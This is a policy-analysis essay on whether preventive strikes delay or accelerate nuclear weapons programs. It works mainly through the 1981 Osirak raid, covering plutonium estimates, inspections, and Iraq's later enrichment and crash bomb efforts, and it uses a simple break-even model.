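# Whether preventive strikes delay or accelerate the weapons programs they target

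## What it means for a strike to delay or accelerate a program

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a threat that may arise later. The best-known targets are nuclear weapons programs. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear program in 2025 and 2026. States have also used sabotage, meaning covert damage by cyberattack, explosives, tampered equipment or the killing of staff. In each case the attacker hopes to delay or prevent the building of a bomb.

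Analysts disagree about whether preventive strikes delay weapons programs or accelerate them, and opinion has shifted more than once. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* recounts that the Osirak raid was almost universally condemned at first, then came to be seen as a milestone in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and later lost some of that reputation. The question has since been extended to AI. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal, states would deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage such projects, so it matters how long sabotage would delay them.

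### Preventive and pre-emptive attacks

A state strikes pre-emptively when it thinks an enemy is about to attack and would rather strike first. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the archetype. A state that attacks preventively faces no imminent threat but would rather fight now than later, usually because it expects the military balance to turn against it, for instance once a rival has a new weapon. RAND calls the Osirak raid a classic preventive attack.

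International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defense but usually rejects a preventive one, so governments and their supporters have a reason to call preventive attacks preemptive. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for both. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's short policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center, 2011) notes that defenders of the Osirak raid also call it preemptive.

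Patrick Sullivan, a US Army colonel, doubts in the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* that a nuclear program has any clear point at which an attack on it stops being preventive. An attacker that waits for a successful test risks nuclear retaliation. Waiting until the rival is weeks or months from having enough material for a bomb requires near-certain intelligence, which is exceedingly hard to get. An attacker that allows a generous margin for error may bomb a peaceful energy program. By the definition above, attacking a state that is racing to produce bomb material is still preventive unless that state is about to attack someone, though some writers call it "preempting."

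### How a state gets to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and each has its own production route.

Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons. The state must then extract it chemically from the used fuel in a separate plant, a step called reprocessing. In *The Osirak fallacy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Betts stresses that a reactor alone can't yield bomb material, though many people assume it can.

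The uranium route needs no reactor. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually in centrifuges that spin uranium gas at high speed. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% uranium-235 or more, and as weapons-grade at about 90%.

The plutonium and enrichment routes offer an attacker very different targets. A reactor is one large, visible, expensive building. In *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025), Michael Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, estimates that a state that loses its plutonium-producing reactor needs at least five to seven years to replace it or to develop enrichment instead. A small secret enrichment plant might need only a few hundred advanced centrifuges, and he thinks Iran could rebuild a significant capability within a year or two of a strike if it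 moved quickly.

Weaponization turns fissile material into a usable bomb. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter lists some of the work involved: shaping explosives to compress the core, building a neutron source to start the chain reaction, machining metal parts, and making the device small enough for an aircraft or missile to carry. Either route requires this work, which is why breakout time differs from time to a weapon, though press coverage often confuses the two. Breakout time is the time needed to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Time to a weapon runs from the decision to build until a usable bomb exists, and it is longer unless much of the weaponization work is already done.

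Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from civil programs to weapons. They raise the odds that other states will notice a diversion in time to act, but they do not physically stop a government from attempting one.

### Three views of what strikes do

Israeli governments have held that strikes delay weapons programs. The Japan Times' *An Israeli strike on Iran would backfire* (2012) quotes Prime Minister Menachem Begin explaining the timing of the Osirak raid two days afterward: "now, not later, because later may be too late, perhaps forever". He expected Iraq to have several bombs within about four years. Former prime minister Ehud Barak said in 2002 that the raid had set Iraq back by as many as 15 years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help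 it achieve strategic stability* (2025) traces the same reasoning, known as the Begin doctrine, through the Syrian strike to the attack on Iran in June 2025.

Kenneth Pollack, formerly of the US National Security Council, makes the more modest claim that the raid only set Iraq back, but that this delay left Saddam Hussein without a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War began. In his view, the war and the inspections that followed then ended the program. Reiter quotes this argument but disputes it. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter rates as the best argued, adds that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to enrichment, where it ran into supply and engineering problems it could not overcome. Eisenstadt argues more generally that delay is valuable because it leaves time for unforeseen events to intervene, as the Gulf War did in Iraq and the civil war of 2011 did in Syria.

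Betts and Reiter think the Osirak case has been misread. Betts finds no evidence that destroying the reactor delayed Iraq's weapons program and suspects that it sped the program up. Reiter argues that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium, that inspectors and the French suppliers would probably have caught any diversion, and that the raid may have hardened Saddam's commitment. Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, calls the general pattern the "preventive war paradox", in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. Sullivan's article for the Modern War Institute discusses this idea.

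Other researchers say the effect depends on the target. Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom* (2011), examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime strikes caused modest delays, while wartime strikes were less effective. In a later summary, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they listed conditions that had helped: the target kept its key facilities in one place, the attacker knew where they were, and the program relied on foreign suppliers who could be scared off.

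In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a strike's effect depends on how far the program has come. A state with only a research effort may decide that starting over isn't worth it. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and it has more reason to, since it has already spent money on the program and powerful people at home have a stake in it. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis rather than a finding. It implies that strikes work better early, but as Kreps and Fuhrmann point out, international law gives strikes the least cover well before a threat is imminent, which is when the successful ones took place.

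### The break-even point

These positions are easier to compare with a little arithmetic. Suppose a program has W years of work left at its present pace. A strike destroys D years of work, so W + D years now remain. The strike also changes the pace, because leaders pour in money or lose heart, and because suppliers stay or leave. Call the new pace k times the old one. The time left after the strike is then

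(W + D) / k

and this is longer than W only if k is below 1 + D/W. That is the break-even point. Below it the strike delays the bomb; above it the strike brings the bomb forward.

Take W = 10 and D = 4, numbers invented for illustration. The break-even pace is 1.4.

| Pace after the strike (k) | Years until the bomb | Compared with no strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 7.5 years later |
| 1.0 | 14 | 4 years later |
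| 1.2 | 11.7 | 1.7 years later |
| 1.4 | 10 | no change |
| 1.5 | 9.3 | 0.7 years sooner |

A backlash does not by itself make a strike fail. In this example, the program can work 20% faster in response and still finish later than it would have without the strike. Evidence that a government "redoubled its efforts" cannot show whether the strike delayed or accelerated the program unless we compare the extra effort with the damage. Budgets and headcounts are also a poor guide, because k measures progress and ten times the staff rarely means ten times the pace.

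The disagreement about Osirak is largely about the size of D. If Betts is right that Iraq did not need the reactor to build a bomb, then losing it barely set the weapons program back, so D is close to zero and the break-even pace is about 1. Any increase in effort would then have produced a bomb sooner. Tamsett's account puts D at many years, in which case even a very determined Iraq would have finished later than it would have without the strike.

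D must also count only time lost on the program's bottleneck. Suppose a state needs six years to produce its fissile material and ten to design a working weapon, and does both at once. A strike that adds three years to material production extends that work to nine years, but the bomb still arrives in year ten. Reiter argues similarly that weapon design alone would probably have kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991, with or without the raid.

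Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis can be put in the same terms. For an advanced program, D is small and k may well exceed 1. For a beginner, D is larger relative to what the program can replace, and k can fall far below 1, or to zero if the leaders give up. However, the break-even point depends on D divided by W, so a given amount of damage is harder to make up late in a program. A state that loses four years when it had two remaining would have to triple its pace to break even. But an advanced program has trained staff and spare parts, so it seldom loses four years to one raid.

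The formula describes a single strike, but Eisenstadt expects that an attack on Iran would have to begin a long campaign, with more strikes and covert action whenever Iran started to rebuild. Each round adds to D and may raise or lower k.

### Whether leaders decide to build, and whether anyone can see

The calculation so far assumes a government determined to build a bomb. Some governments want only the option. These threshold states could build a weapon quickly but have not chosen to. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which the risk of a quick dash to a bomb may deter enemies, but the same capability may invite a preventive attack. Before June 2025, Iran was in this position, and US intelligence consistently assessed that it was not working on weaponization, according to Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons*.

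For a threshold state, a strike can lengthen the time needed to build a weapon and also raise the chance that leaders decide to build one. In another invented example, a strike lengthens the time from one year to two but raises the chance from 25% to 50%. The example assumes that leaders decide at once if they decide at all, and that nobody interferes afterwards.

| Time after the strike | Chance that a bomb exists, no strike | Chance that a bomb exists, after the strike |
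|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |
| 18 months | 25% | 0% |
| 30 months | 25% | 50% |

This strike delays any bomb by a year and doubles the chance that there will be one. An official who says the program lost a year and a critic who says the strike made a nuclear-armed rival more likely are both correct. Whether the strike was worthwhile depends on what the attacker does with the extra year.

Bomb damage does not show how a strike has changed the probability that a state will build a weapon. In *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran* (2025), Eisenstadt describes two possible effects on Iranian politics. The strikes could strengthen those in Tehran who want a weapon. They could also help those who prefer to keep only the option of building one, who can argue that Israeli intelligence has penetrated the program so thoroughly that it would not survive a rush to build a bomb.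 Both effects seem plausible.

A strike can also make a program harder for outsiders to monitor. A government whose declared sites have been bombed has a reason to hide the next ones and keep inspectors away from them. The Duelfer Report, the US account of Iraq's weapons programs published after the 2003 invasion, concluded that the loss of Osirak and the failure to replace it led Iraq to "a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005). The Belfer Center brief warns that a strike may also give the attacker a false sense of security, since destroying a building can make the problem look solved.

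Losing sight of a program makes the next strike harder because, as Fuhrmann and Kreps observe, no air force can target a site it does not know about. It also leaves everyone guessing at W, D and k, though it does not directly change how long the bomb takes. Hiding can slow the target's work, however. Eisenstadt estimated that rebuilding Iranian enrichment would take a year or two if Iran hurried, and significantly longer if it went slowly enough to avoid detection. Secrecy can therefore lower k while also making it harder to measure.

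### Why every verdict rests on a counterfactual

Saying that a strike delayed a bomb means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the strike (the counterfactual). Nobody observes the counterfactual, which in the formula is W, the time the program would have taken if left alone.

The same fact can therefore support opposite conclusions. Tamsett takes Iraq's lack of a nuclear weapon in 1991 as proof that the raid worked. Reiter replies that Iraq would have had none in 1991 even without the raid, so the lack of one proves nothing about the raid's effect. They disagree about what the reactor could have produced if it had stayed standing, what inspectors would have seen, and whether Saddam would have started a secret program anyway.

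Even the observed half of the comparison is often incomplete. War cut short the program that Iraq built after 1981, so historians who calculate the "years of delay" from the Osirak strike have to estimate both when that program would have produced a bomb and when its predecessor would have.

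## Osirak: what the reactor could have produced if left standing

Israel destroyed Osirak before it began operating, so nobody measured how much plutonium it could make. Any claim about how long the strike delayed Iraq's weapons program therefore depends on an estimate of what the reactor would have produced and a guess at how much of that Iraq could have taken without anyone stopping it.

### From the sale to the raid

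Reiter recounts that around the end of 1974 Iraq began negotiating with France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently and would have yielded enough for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply Osirak, a research reactor rated at 70 megawatts of heat, along with a much smaller reactor. Engineers use research reactors of this type to expose materials to neutrons, and the core sits in an open pool of ordinary water, visible from above.

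Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliged it to forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. The contract added further controls. Bennett Ramberg, in his article for the Arms Control Association, lists automatic cameras around the core, lead seals on the fuel rods and French management of the reactor through 1989. France also promised to withhold fuel if it found evidence of misuse.

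None of this reassured Israel. Ford (2005), in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, counts seven years of Israeli diplomatic and covert efforts before the raid. Israeli diplomats pushed France to cancel the sale, and officials leaked warnings to the press. On 6 April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor core in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French Mediterranean coast, where it was awaiting shipment. (Reiter puts the explosions near Toulouse, possibly a slip for Toulon, which is next to La Seyne.) Ramberg thinks destroying the core would have set Iraq back by years. Three people working on the project were also killed. Ramberg attributes the killings to Israel, while Reiter says only that Israeli agents may have been responsible.

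By the autumn of 1980, Israeli military intelligence expected the reactor to start up between July and November 1981, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. Begin wanted to strike before then so that the bombs would not scatter radioactive material. His security cabinet met on 14 October 1980 and argued for hours. Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that the raid would succeed. Begin got his way, and on 7 June 1981 eight F-16s dropped 16 bombs and destroyed the reactor in under two minutes. The UN Security Council condemned the attack on 19 June, and in September the IAEA's member states suspended technical assistance to Israel, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*.

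### How Osirak could have made plutonium

Osirak's fuel was 93% uranium-235, so it contained very little uranium-238, the isotope that turns into plutonium. Hans Gruemm, the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards, says in *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981) that only negligible plutonium would have built up in the fuel itself. Tamuz was the Iraqi name for the reactors. To make a useful quantity of plutonium, Iraq would have had to put natural or depleted uranium close to the core, where neutrons escaping the core could reach it. Iraq had such uranium, and the IAEA had known this since the end of 1979.

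Gruemm describes the most productive arrangement. Operators would remove the reflector elements, which bounce escaping neutrons back into the fuel, and place 15 to 20 uranium elements among the fuel elements. They would also surround the core with a layer of uranium, called a blanket. They would later remove the irradiated uranium and extract its plutonium, presumably in the shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, or "hot cells", that Italy had supplied.

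Some supporters of the raid claimed that Iraq could have used a hidden laboratory beneath the reactor to make plutonium. Gruemm replied that the room housed the control-rod drives and lay under thick concrete and steel, which would have blocked the neutrons. A separate underground channel could have received a neutron beam, but it would have made much less plutonium than the blanket.

### Why the estimates run from 1 to 25 kilograms a year

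Reiter collects most of the published estimates. The table adds one from Gruemm and one from a CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983). The last two columns divide the plutonium needed for a bomb by the yearly output. Reiter says 5 kg is required for the most sophisticated miniaturized design, which Iraq may not have been able to build. The IAEA's planning figure is 8 kg.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Years to 5 kg | Years to 8 kg |
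|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, uranium in vacant core positions | about 1 kg | 5 | 8 |
| Iraqis, late 1979 | about 2 kg | 2.5 | 4 |
| French | about 4 kg | 1.3 | 2 |
| Israelis | about 8 kg | 0.6 | 1 |
| CIA, with a blanket | up to 10 kg | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gruemm, best arrangement | 8 to 16 kg | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Much of the variation in estimates of Osirak's potential plutonium output comes from different assumptions about how Iraq would have used the reactor. The CIA's own estimate is ten times higher with a uranium blanket around the core. People who cite 1 kg and people who cite 8 or 10 kg may therefore agree about the physics but assume Iraq would have run the reactor differently.

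Plutonium output also depends on the reactor's power. As a rough rule, an efficient plutonium-producing reactor yields about a gram per megawatt-day of heat. Osirak running at 70 megawatts every day of the year would generate about 25,500 megawatt-days (70 × 365), which by this rule gives roughly 25 kg. Tamsett's figure is thus close to what a purpose-built plutonium reactor of the same rated power would produce if it never shut down. Osirak was not that kind of reactor, and Reiter notes that a heavy-water attachment would have limited it to 40 megawatts. At that power the same rule gives about 15 kg, near the top of Gruemm's range. Reiter seems to be right that Tamsett's number is much too high.

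At the other extreme, the US Congressional Research Service estimated shortly after the raid that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to accumulate plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection. This figure, which Reiter cites prominently, implies less than 1 kg a year, below even the CIA's lower estimate, so it presumably assumes that the reactor would have spent little time making plutonium. A government determined to get a bomb might have run it harder. The CIA's interagency memorandum *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options* (1979) said that Iraq could load natural uranium into core positions and have enough plutonium for a weapon after running the reactor around the clock for at least two years. That implies up to about 4 kg a year, close to the French figure.

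By most technical estimates, if Iraq had been free to use the reactor as it liked, it could have made enough plutonium for a bomb within a few years, and perhaps within one. Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated?* reported little doubt among experts that a modified Osirak could make bomb-grade plutonium. Reiter accepts that it could have made some, but argues mostly that Iraq would not have been free to use the reactor that way.

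### Who would have noticed

French technicians were to be at the reactor continuously and file daily reports. The IAEA planned to inspect every two weeks once Iraq held more fuel, and expected to install tamper-proof cameras to monitor the reactor between visits. Anyone looking into the pool would have seen a blanket around the core, and Gruemm adds that the blanket might have needed conspicuous extra cooling equipment. Reiter reports that making plutonium for a single weapon would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool, or more than three a day if spread over a year. Each rod was about a meter long and weighed up to 20 kg. The operators would also have had to shut the reactor down, falsify its records and rearrange the core to avoid suspicion.

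Iraq's fuel orders would have revealed plutonium production even if nobody at the site had noticed it. Producing plutonium at the full rate uses up fuel faster than research does. CIA analysts estimated that Iraq would have needed about six core loads instead of three or four, and they thought the French were bound to notice. Iraq could not make this fuel itself, so France could have halted production by refusing the next shipment.

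Gruemm had an interest in this argument because the raid had called his department's work into question, and the French had a sale to defend. The CIA's agreement therefore carries more weight. Its analysts strongly believed that Iraq could hardly build a blanket without the IAEA or the French detecting it. The 1979 memorandum had already concluded that Iraq could not secretly use the simpler method of loading uranium plates into the core.

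Reiter's argument about the type of fuel is weaker. In the late 1970s the French developed a fuel called Caramel, whose uranium was enriched to only about 7% and could not be used directly in a bomb. They asked Iraq to accept it in place of the 93% fuel. Iraq refused, and France gave way, largely because Caramel was not yet commercially available. France did not decide to insist on Caramel for future shipments until December 1981, six months after the raid. Reiter thinks France might have done this even without the raid, since François Mitterrand, who had become president in May, favored tighter export controls. He concedes that some experts credit the raid for the decision, but he finds no solid evidence that it was the cause.

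Reiter also says that Caramel is less suited to plutonium production. The CIA's 1983 assessment says that switching to low-enriched fuel would stop Iraq from diverting bomb-grade uranium, but that Iraq could still make plutonium by putting natural uranium in or around the core. With Caramel, preventing plutonium production would still have depended on inspectors.

### The case against trusting the inspectors

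Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told a congressional subcommittee after the raid that there were no provisions for cameras in the reactor. Reiter answers that Iraq and the IAEA had not yet drawn up the detailed inspection agreement because the reactor was not running, and that the agreement would very likely have included cameras. Richter's critics pointed out that he had never worked on Iraq for the agency, but he may still have been right that no agreement on cameras existed when Israel had to decide. Gruemm says Iraq had indicated that it would accept any arrangement that did not single it out, but this was not a signed commitment.

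Iraq had also refused inspectors access for a few months after an Iranian air raid on the site in September 1980, saying that the building was unsafe. When they returned in January 1981, they had to work at night under wartime blackout rules, using flashlights in some of the rooms. They accounted for all the fuel, and some French technicians had stayed on site during the gap. But the episode showed that Iraq could use a war to justify delaying an inspection, and a blackout could also have made the cameras useless. Other critics noted that research reactor operators routinely move irradiated samples in and out, so some of the 1,200 movements might have looked ordinary.

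Reiter replies that these excuses would have had to fool the resident technicians as well as the visiting inspectors, and that the fuel consumption would still have been noticeable. This seems convincing to me for a slow, secret diversion, but only if France was willing to act on what its technicians saw.

France had already conceded on the fuel, and Iraq was a valuable customer. But France declined to rebuild the reactor after the raid, even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay.

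Detection might not have mattered if Iraq had openly abandoned safeguards. Gruemm quotes the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who considered safeguards good and reasonable while a country respected them, but pointed out that it could repudiate them or leave the NPT at three months' notice. Gruemm took this point seriously and asked whether the Security Council's punishments were as dependable as the inspections.

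If the CIA's six core loads are a yearly requirement, its figure of 10 kg of plutonium a year comes to less than 2 kg per load. Iraq had one load, so if it had expelled everyone, it would have run out of fuel with well under half the plutonium a bomb needs, unless France had by then delivered several more loads. The Iraqi physicist Imad Khadduri says much the same in his memoir, where he calls the whole idea "delusional".

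Iraq could also have made a bomb directly from the French reactor fuel, which was weapons-grade uranium, instead of producing plutonium. According to the 1979 memorandum, Iraq might have had a bomb this way as early as 1981, though 1983 or 1984 was more likely. That forecast was based on a first load for each of the two reactors, about 24 kg in all. France had delivered only about 12 kg, roughly half the 25 kg the IAEA uses as its planning figure for a uranium bomb. Using this fuel for a bomb would also have meant openly violating safeguards.

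Using the reactor's uranium fuel was the shortest route to a bomb, and the raid left that option open. When IAEA inspectors visited in November 1981, they found all 39 fuel assemblies, 38 of them in the pool of the smaller reactor, which the bombs had missed. Iraq later tried to use this uranium in a rushed effort to build a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War.

Ford credits the raid with at least five to ten years of relief from an Iraqi nuclear threat. The reactor's loss could account for that much delay only if Iraq would otherwise have obtained a bomb's worth of plutonium in the 1980s without the French or the IAEA detecting it, or persuaded France to keep supplying fuel after Iraq was caught.

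### Whether Iraq had a weapons program before 1981

Israeli leaders were right that Saddam wanted a bomb. On 8 September 1975, as vice president, he publicly called the reactor purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Ramberg, drawing on Iraqi records that US forces captured after 2003, says Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel.

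It is less clear whether anyone was carrying out these plans. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who left Iraq and published a memoir in 2000, reports that in December 1979 Saddam directly ordered his scientists to build a weapon in defiance of the NPT. *Reemerging Nuclear Weapon Program*, a US intelligence report from after 2001, says that the program "probably began in 1975" and at first aimed to recover plutonium from Osirak.

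In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer concludes from several new Iraqi sources that the raid triggered a covert weapons program "that did not previously exist". She interviewed Jafar Dhia Jafar, who later ran the program, and other scientists. In her account, which Ramberg quotes, Iraq's pursuit of a weapons capability before the raid was "directionless and disorganized". It lacked consistent political direction, basic organizational resources and large facilities free of outside oversight. Saddam had also imprisoned two senior scientists, Hussain al-Shahristani and Jafar.

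In October 1979, US analysts had no hard evidence that Iraq had decided to acquire nuclear weapons, but they believed it had at least decided to put itself in a position to do so. They expected it to avoid conspicuous shortcuts, such as seizing the French fuel or misusing the reactors, except as a last resort, and thought it was unlikely to try to build weapons before the late 1980s. This is consistent with Hamza's account, because his order came two months later. The 1983 assessment describes Iraq's nuclear program just before the raid as still rudimentary and far behind Pakistan's.

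Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a program. Iraq was buying reactors, laboratories and training useful for a bomb, and its leader wanted one. If that is enough, the program dates from about 1975. If a program needs a team with orders, a budget and a plan for obtaining fissile material, there is little evidence of one before June 1981. The second definition matters more for measuring delay, because without a plan there is no schedule for the raid to set back, and the W in the break-even formula has no definite value.

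### How far to trust the sources

Reiter says Hamza provides the most detail about the program before 1991, but Hamza is also the least reliable witness. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, called him a "professional liar" and said some of his documents were fakes. Khadduri and the former weapons inspector Scott Ritter say he was generally not involved in weapons research. David Albright, another former inspector, wrote an article with him in 1998 and later concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate his experiences. Former US officials Richard Perle and James Woolsey defended him.

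Hamza's statements about Osirak also changed. In the 1998 article, he and Albright said the Iraqis believed they could remove uranium between inspections and defeat the cameras. In 2003 he said, "It was difficult to cheat using that reactor", and estimated its output at well below a bomb's worth a year. Yet he has claimed that Iraq would have had a weapon by 1990 without the raid. Reiter cites only Hamza's memoir for the order of December 1979, so that order is best treated as unconfirmed.

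The other scientists have fewer critics, but they were not neutral either. Jafar and Khadduri both worked on the later program, and blaming Israel's bombs for it shifts some of the responsibility away from them and their colleagues. Jafar was also in prison for most or all of the time between the alleged order and the raid, so he may not have known about the order. Khadduri claims that the weapons program began only after the attack, which even Reiter considers an overstatement. Khadduri also writes as if the reactor would have run on Caramel, but France had delivered 93% enriched fuel. Mahdi Obeidi, who later worked on centrifuges, doubted that the reactor could make fissile material quickly and reported faulty aluminum pipes that would have cost about $25 million to repair.

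The scientists have outside support, at least on the reactor's limits. Arms Control Wonk noted in 2005 that their accounts of a small output under inspection matched the IAEA's technical analysis of 1981. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021), US documents released that year strongly suggest that the Europeans building the reactor had already secretly contained Iraq's ambitions. But these documents are largely cables summarizing diplomatic exchanges, and European officials had every reason to tell Washington that the matter was under control.

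CIA analysts could assess the French reactor from its design, but they knew little about what Iraqis were doing elsewhere. In June 1983 they still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq, nearly two years after Saddam, by Jafar's account, had ordered one. Their failure to find a program in 1979 is therefore weak evidence that none existed, but their calculations about fuel and plutonium did not depend on knowing Saddam's plans.

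## Osirak: what Iraq built after the raid

In September 1981, three months after the raid, Saddam brought Jafar back from detention to work on Iraq's nuclear program, which Jafar later ran. Saddam told him that Iraq could not keep Israel at bay without a deterrent, and that its goal "from today" was to recover from the bombing and build a nuclear weapon in secret. Reiter takes this account of their meeting from the memoirs of Jafar and two colleagues.

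Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, arguing that Iraq's enemies would treat a withdrawal as proof of its intentions. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said, according to the British journalists Shyam Bhatia and Daniel McGrory. As long as Iraq remained a member, IAEA inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, and Iraq let the world believe that its nuclear projects had ended there. According to Reiter, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise industrial sites, hide their heat from reconnaissance, and build walls that would blow away in an attack but leave the structure standing for quick repair. Bhatia and McGrory believe that Saddam learned from the raid to split the program into hundreds of research units and put them underground if possible, according to a review of their book in the Washington Times (2000).

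### The turn to uranium enrichment

Inspectors reconstructed most of this history after the 1991 war. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, combines their findings with Iraqi progress reports they seized and his own interviews. He writes that after the raid, Iraq decided to replace the reactor, develop uranium enrichment, and keep anything outside safeguards strictly secret. Iraqi scientists had already studied enrichment before June 1981, but Iraq later declared that its leaders approved an enrichment program only after the bombing. In late 1981, Iraq set up an office under Jafar to run the program.

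Jafar's office preferred electromagnetic separation, which turns uranium into a beam of charged particles and bends it with a large magnet. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter than uranium-238, so it curves more sharply and lands in a different collector. The United States had enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way and had since declassified much of the technology. Iraq could buy the main equipment without running into export controls, and nothing in the machines had to spin at high speed, which suited inexperienced engineers. But the method was expensive, needed many workers and wasted uranium. The second choice was gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a porous barrier. The scientists rejected centrifuges as too difficult.

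Progress was slow, and the first Iraqi separator did not separate any uranium until January 1986. In April 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to construct a plant at Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, which was to hold 90 separators and make 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. Iraq buried the plant's power lines to hide how much electricity it used. It also began a copy of the plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km northwest of Baghdad, so that one might survive if an enemy found and bombed the other.

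Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) reports that in 1985 Saddam's leading scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody dared tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal. Saddam then put Kamal in charge of the weapons program.

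Kamal ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help, and the centrifuge work benefited most. Obeidi's team took up centrifuges in August 1987 after failing to make diffusion work. A year later Bruno Stemmler, a German centrifuge expert, brought them secret design drawings. Another German, Karl Heinz Schaab, supplied carbon-fiber rotors and helped assemble the first prototype in the spring of 1990. Albright considers this help key to Iraq's steady progress. Iraq had a prototype running less than three years after starting centrifuge work, while the electromagnetic program, begun in 1981, was still struggling.

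### The abandoned reactor

Iraq at first kept pursuing plutonium. It tried to get France to rebuild Osirak, and it asked companies in several countries about an underground reactor. One foreign firm judged that other countries' intelligence agencies would probably detect a reactor even if it were underground.

According to its own declarations, Iraq began Project 182 in 1985, a secret 40-megawatt reactor modeled on a Canadian design. The reactor would have run on natural uranium and used heavy water to slow the neutrons, a combination that could have made 8 to 10 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year. Iraq planned to salvage pumps, heat exchangers and generators from the wreck of Osirak, and to house the reactor in a building that could withstand a direct missile hit.

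Iraq never began building the heavy-water reactor. The IAEA reports that Iraq let the project lapse in mid-1988, when it was still a study, because electromagnetic enrichment had priority for resources. The reactor would have needed 30 to 40 tonnes of heavy water, but Iraqi work on producing it had not gone beyond reading the literature and preliminary laboratory measurements. Iraq succeeded in recovering plutonium only on a laboratory scale. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an IAEA report that Iraqi chemists recovered about five grams, using fuel from the country's old Soviet-supplied reactor.

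Hamza says Project 182 dates from the late 1970s. If so, Iraq was planning a secret plutonium reactor before Israel attacked, and the raid did less to push it toward secrecy than Jafar and his colleagues claim. But other Iraqi officials told inspectors the project began in 1985, and the plan to reuse Osirak's parts would have made little sense while Osirak was standing.

### The crash effort of 1990

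Iraq told inspectors that it formally decided to build nuclear weapons only in 1988, when it expected to have its own enriched uranium within a few years. It wanted the first weapon by the summer of 1991. When it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its enrichment plants were still far from producing enough material for a bomb.

Kamal therefore ordered his scientists to make a bomb within six months, using the safeguarded uranium fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for Iraq's research reactors. Iraq had 175 fuel elements containing 39.5 kg of uranium enriched to about 84% on average. The scientists planned to dissolve the fuel, recover the uranium, enrich part of it further in about 50 centrifuges, and cast the metal for one device.

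Iraq finished installing the recovery equipment just before the allied bombing began on 17 January 1991. By then it had cut the ends off one fuel element. The centrifuges were further behind. Only about 20 of the 50 rotors in stock were good enough, and the embargo after the invasion of Kuwait had held up a machine for making more. The IAEA found that weaponization work appeared to have stopped at the end of January.

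Inspectors concluded that Iraq could not have met Kamal's deadline. Several thought Iraq might have finished a crude device by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved its remaining problems. The device would have been too large to fit on a missile. The design nearing completion was about 120 cm across, and Iraq's Al Hussein missile needed a warhead of 70 to 80 cm.

### How close Iraq was

| Part of the program | Position when the bombing began | Iraq's aim |
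|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic plant at Al Tarmiya | 8 of 90 separators installed | 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year |
| Centrifuges | test machines, with one working by August 1990 | 1,000 machines making 10 kg a year |
| Secret reactor | abandoned in 1988 | 8 to 10 kg of plutonium a year |
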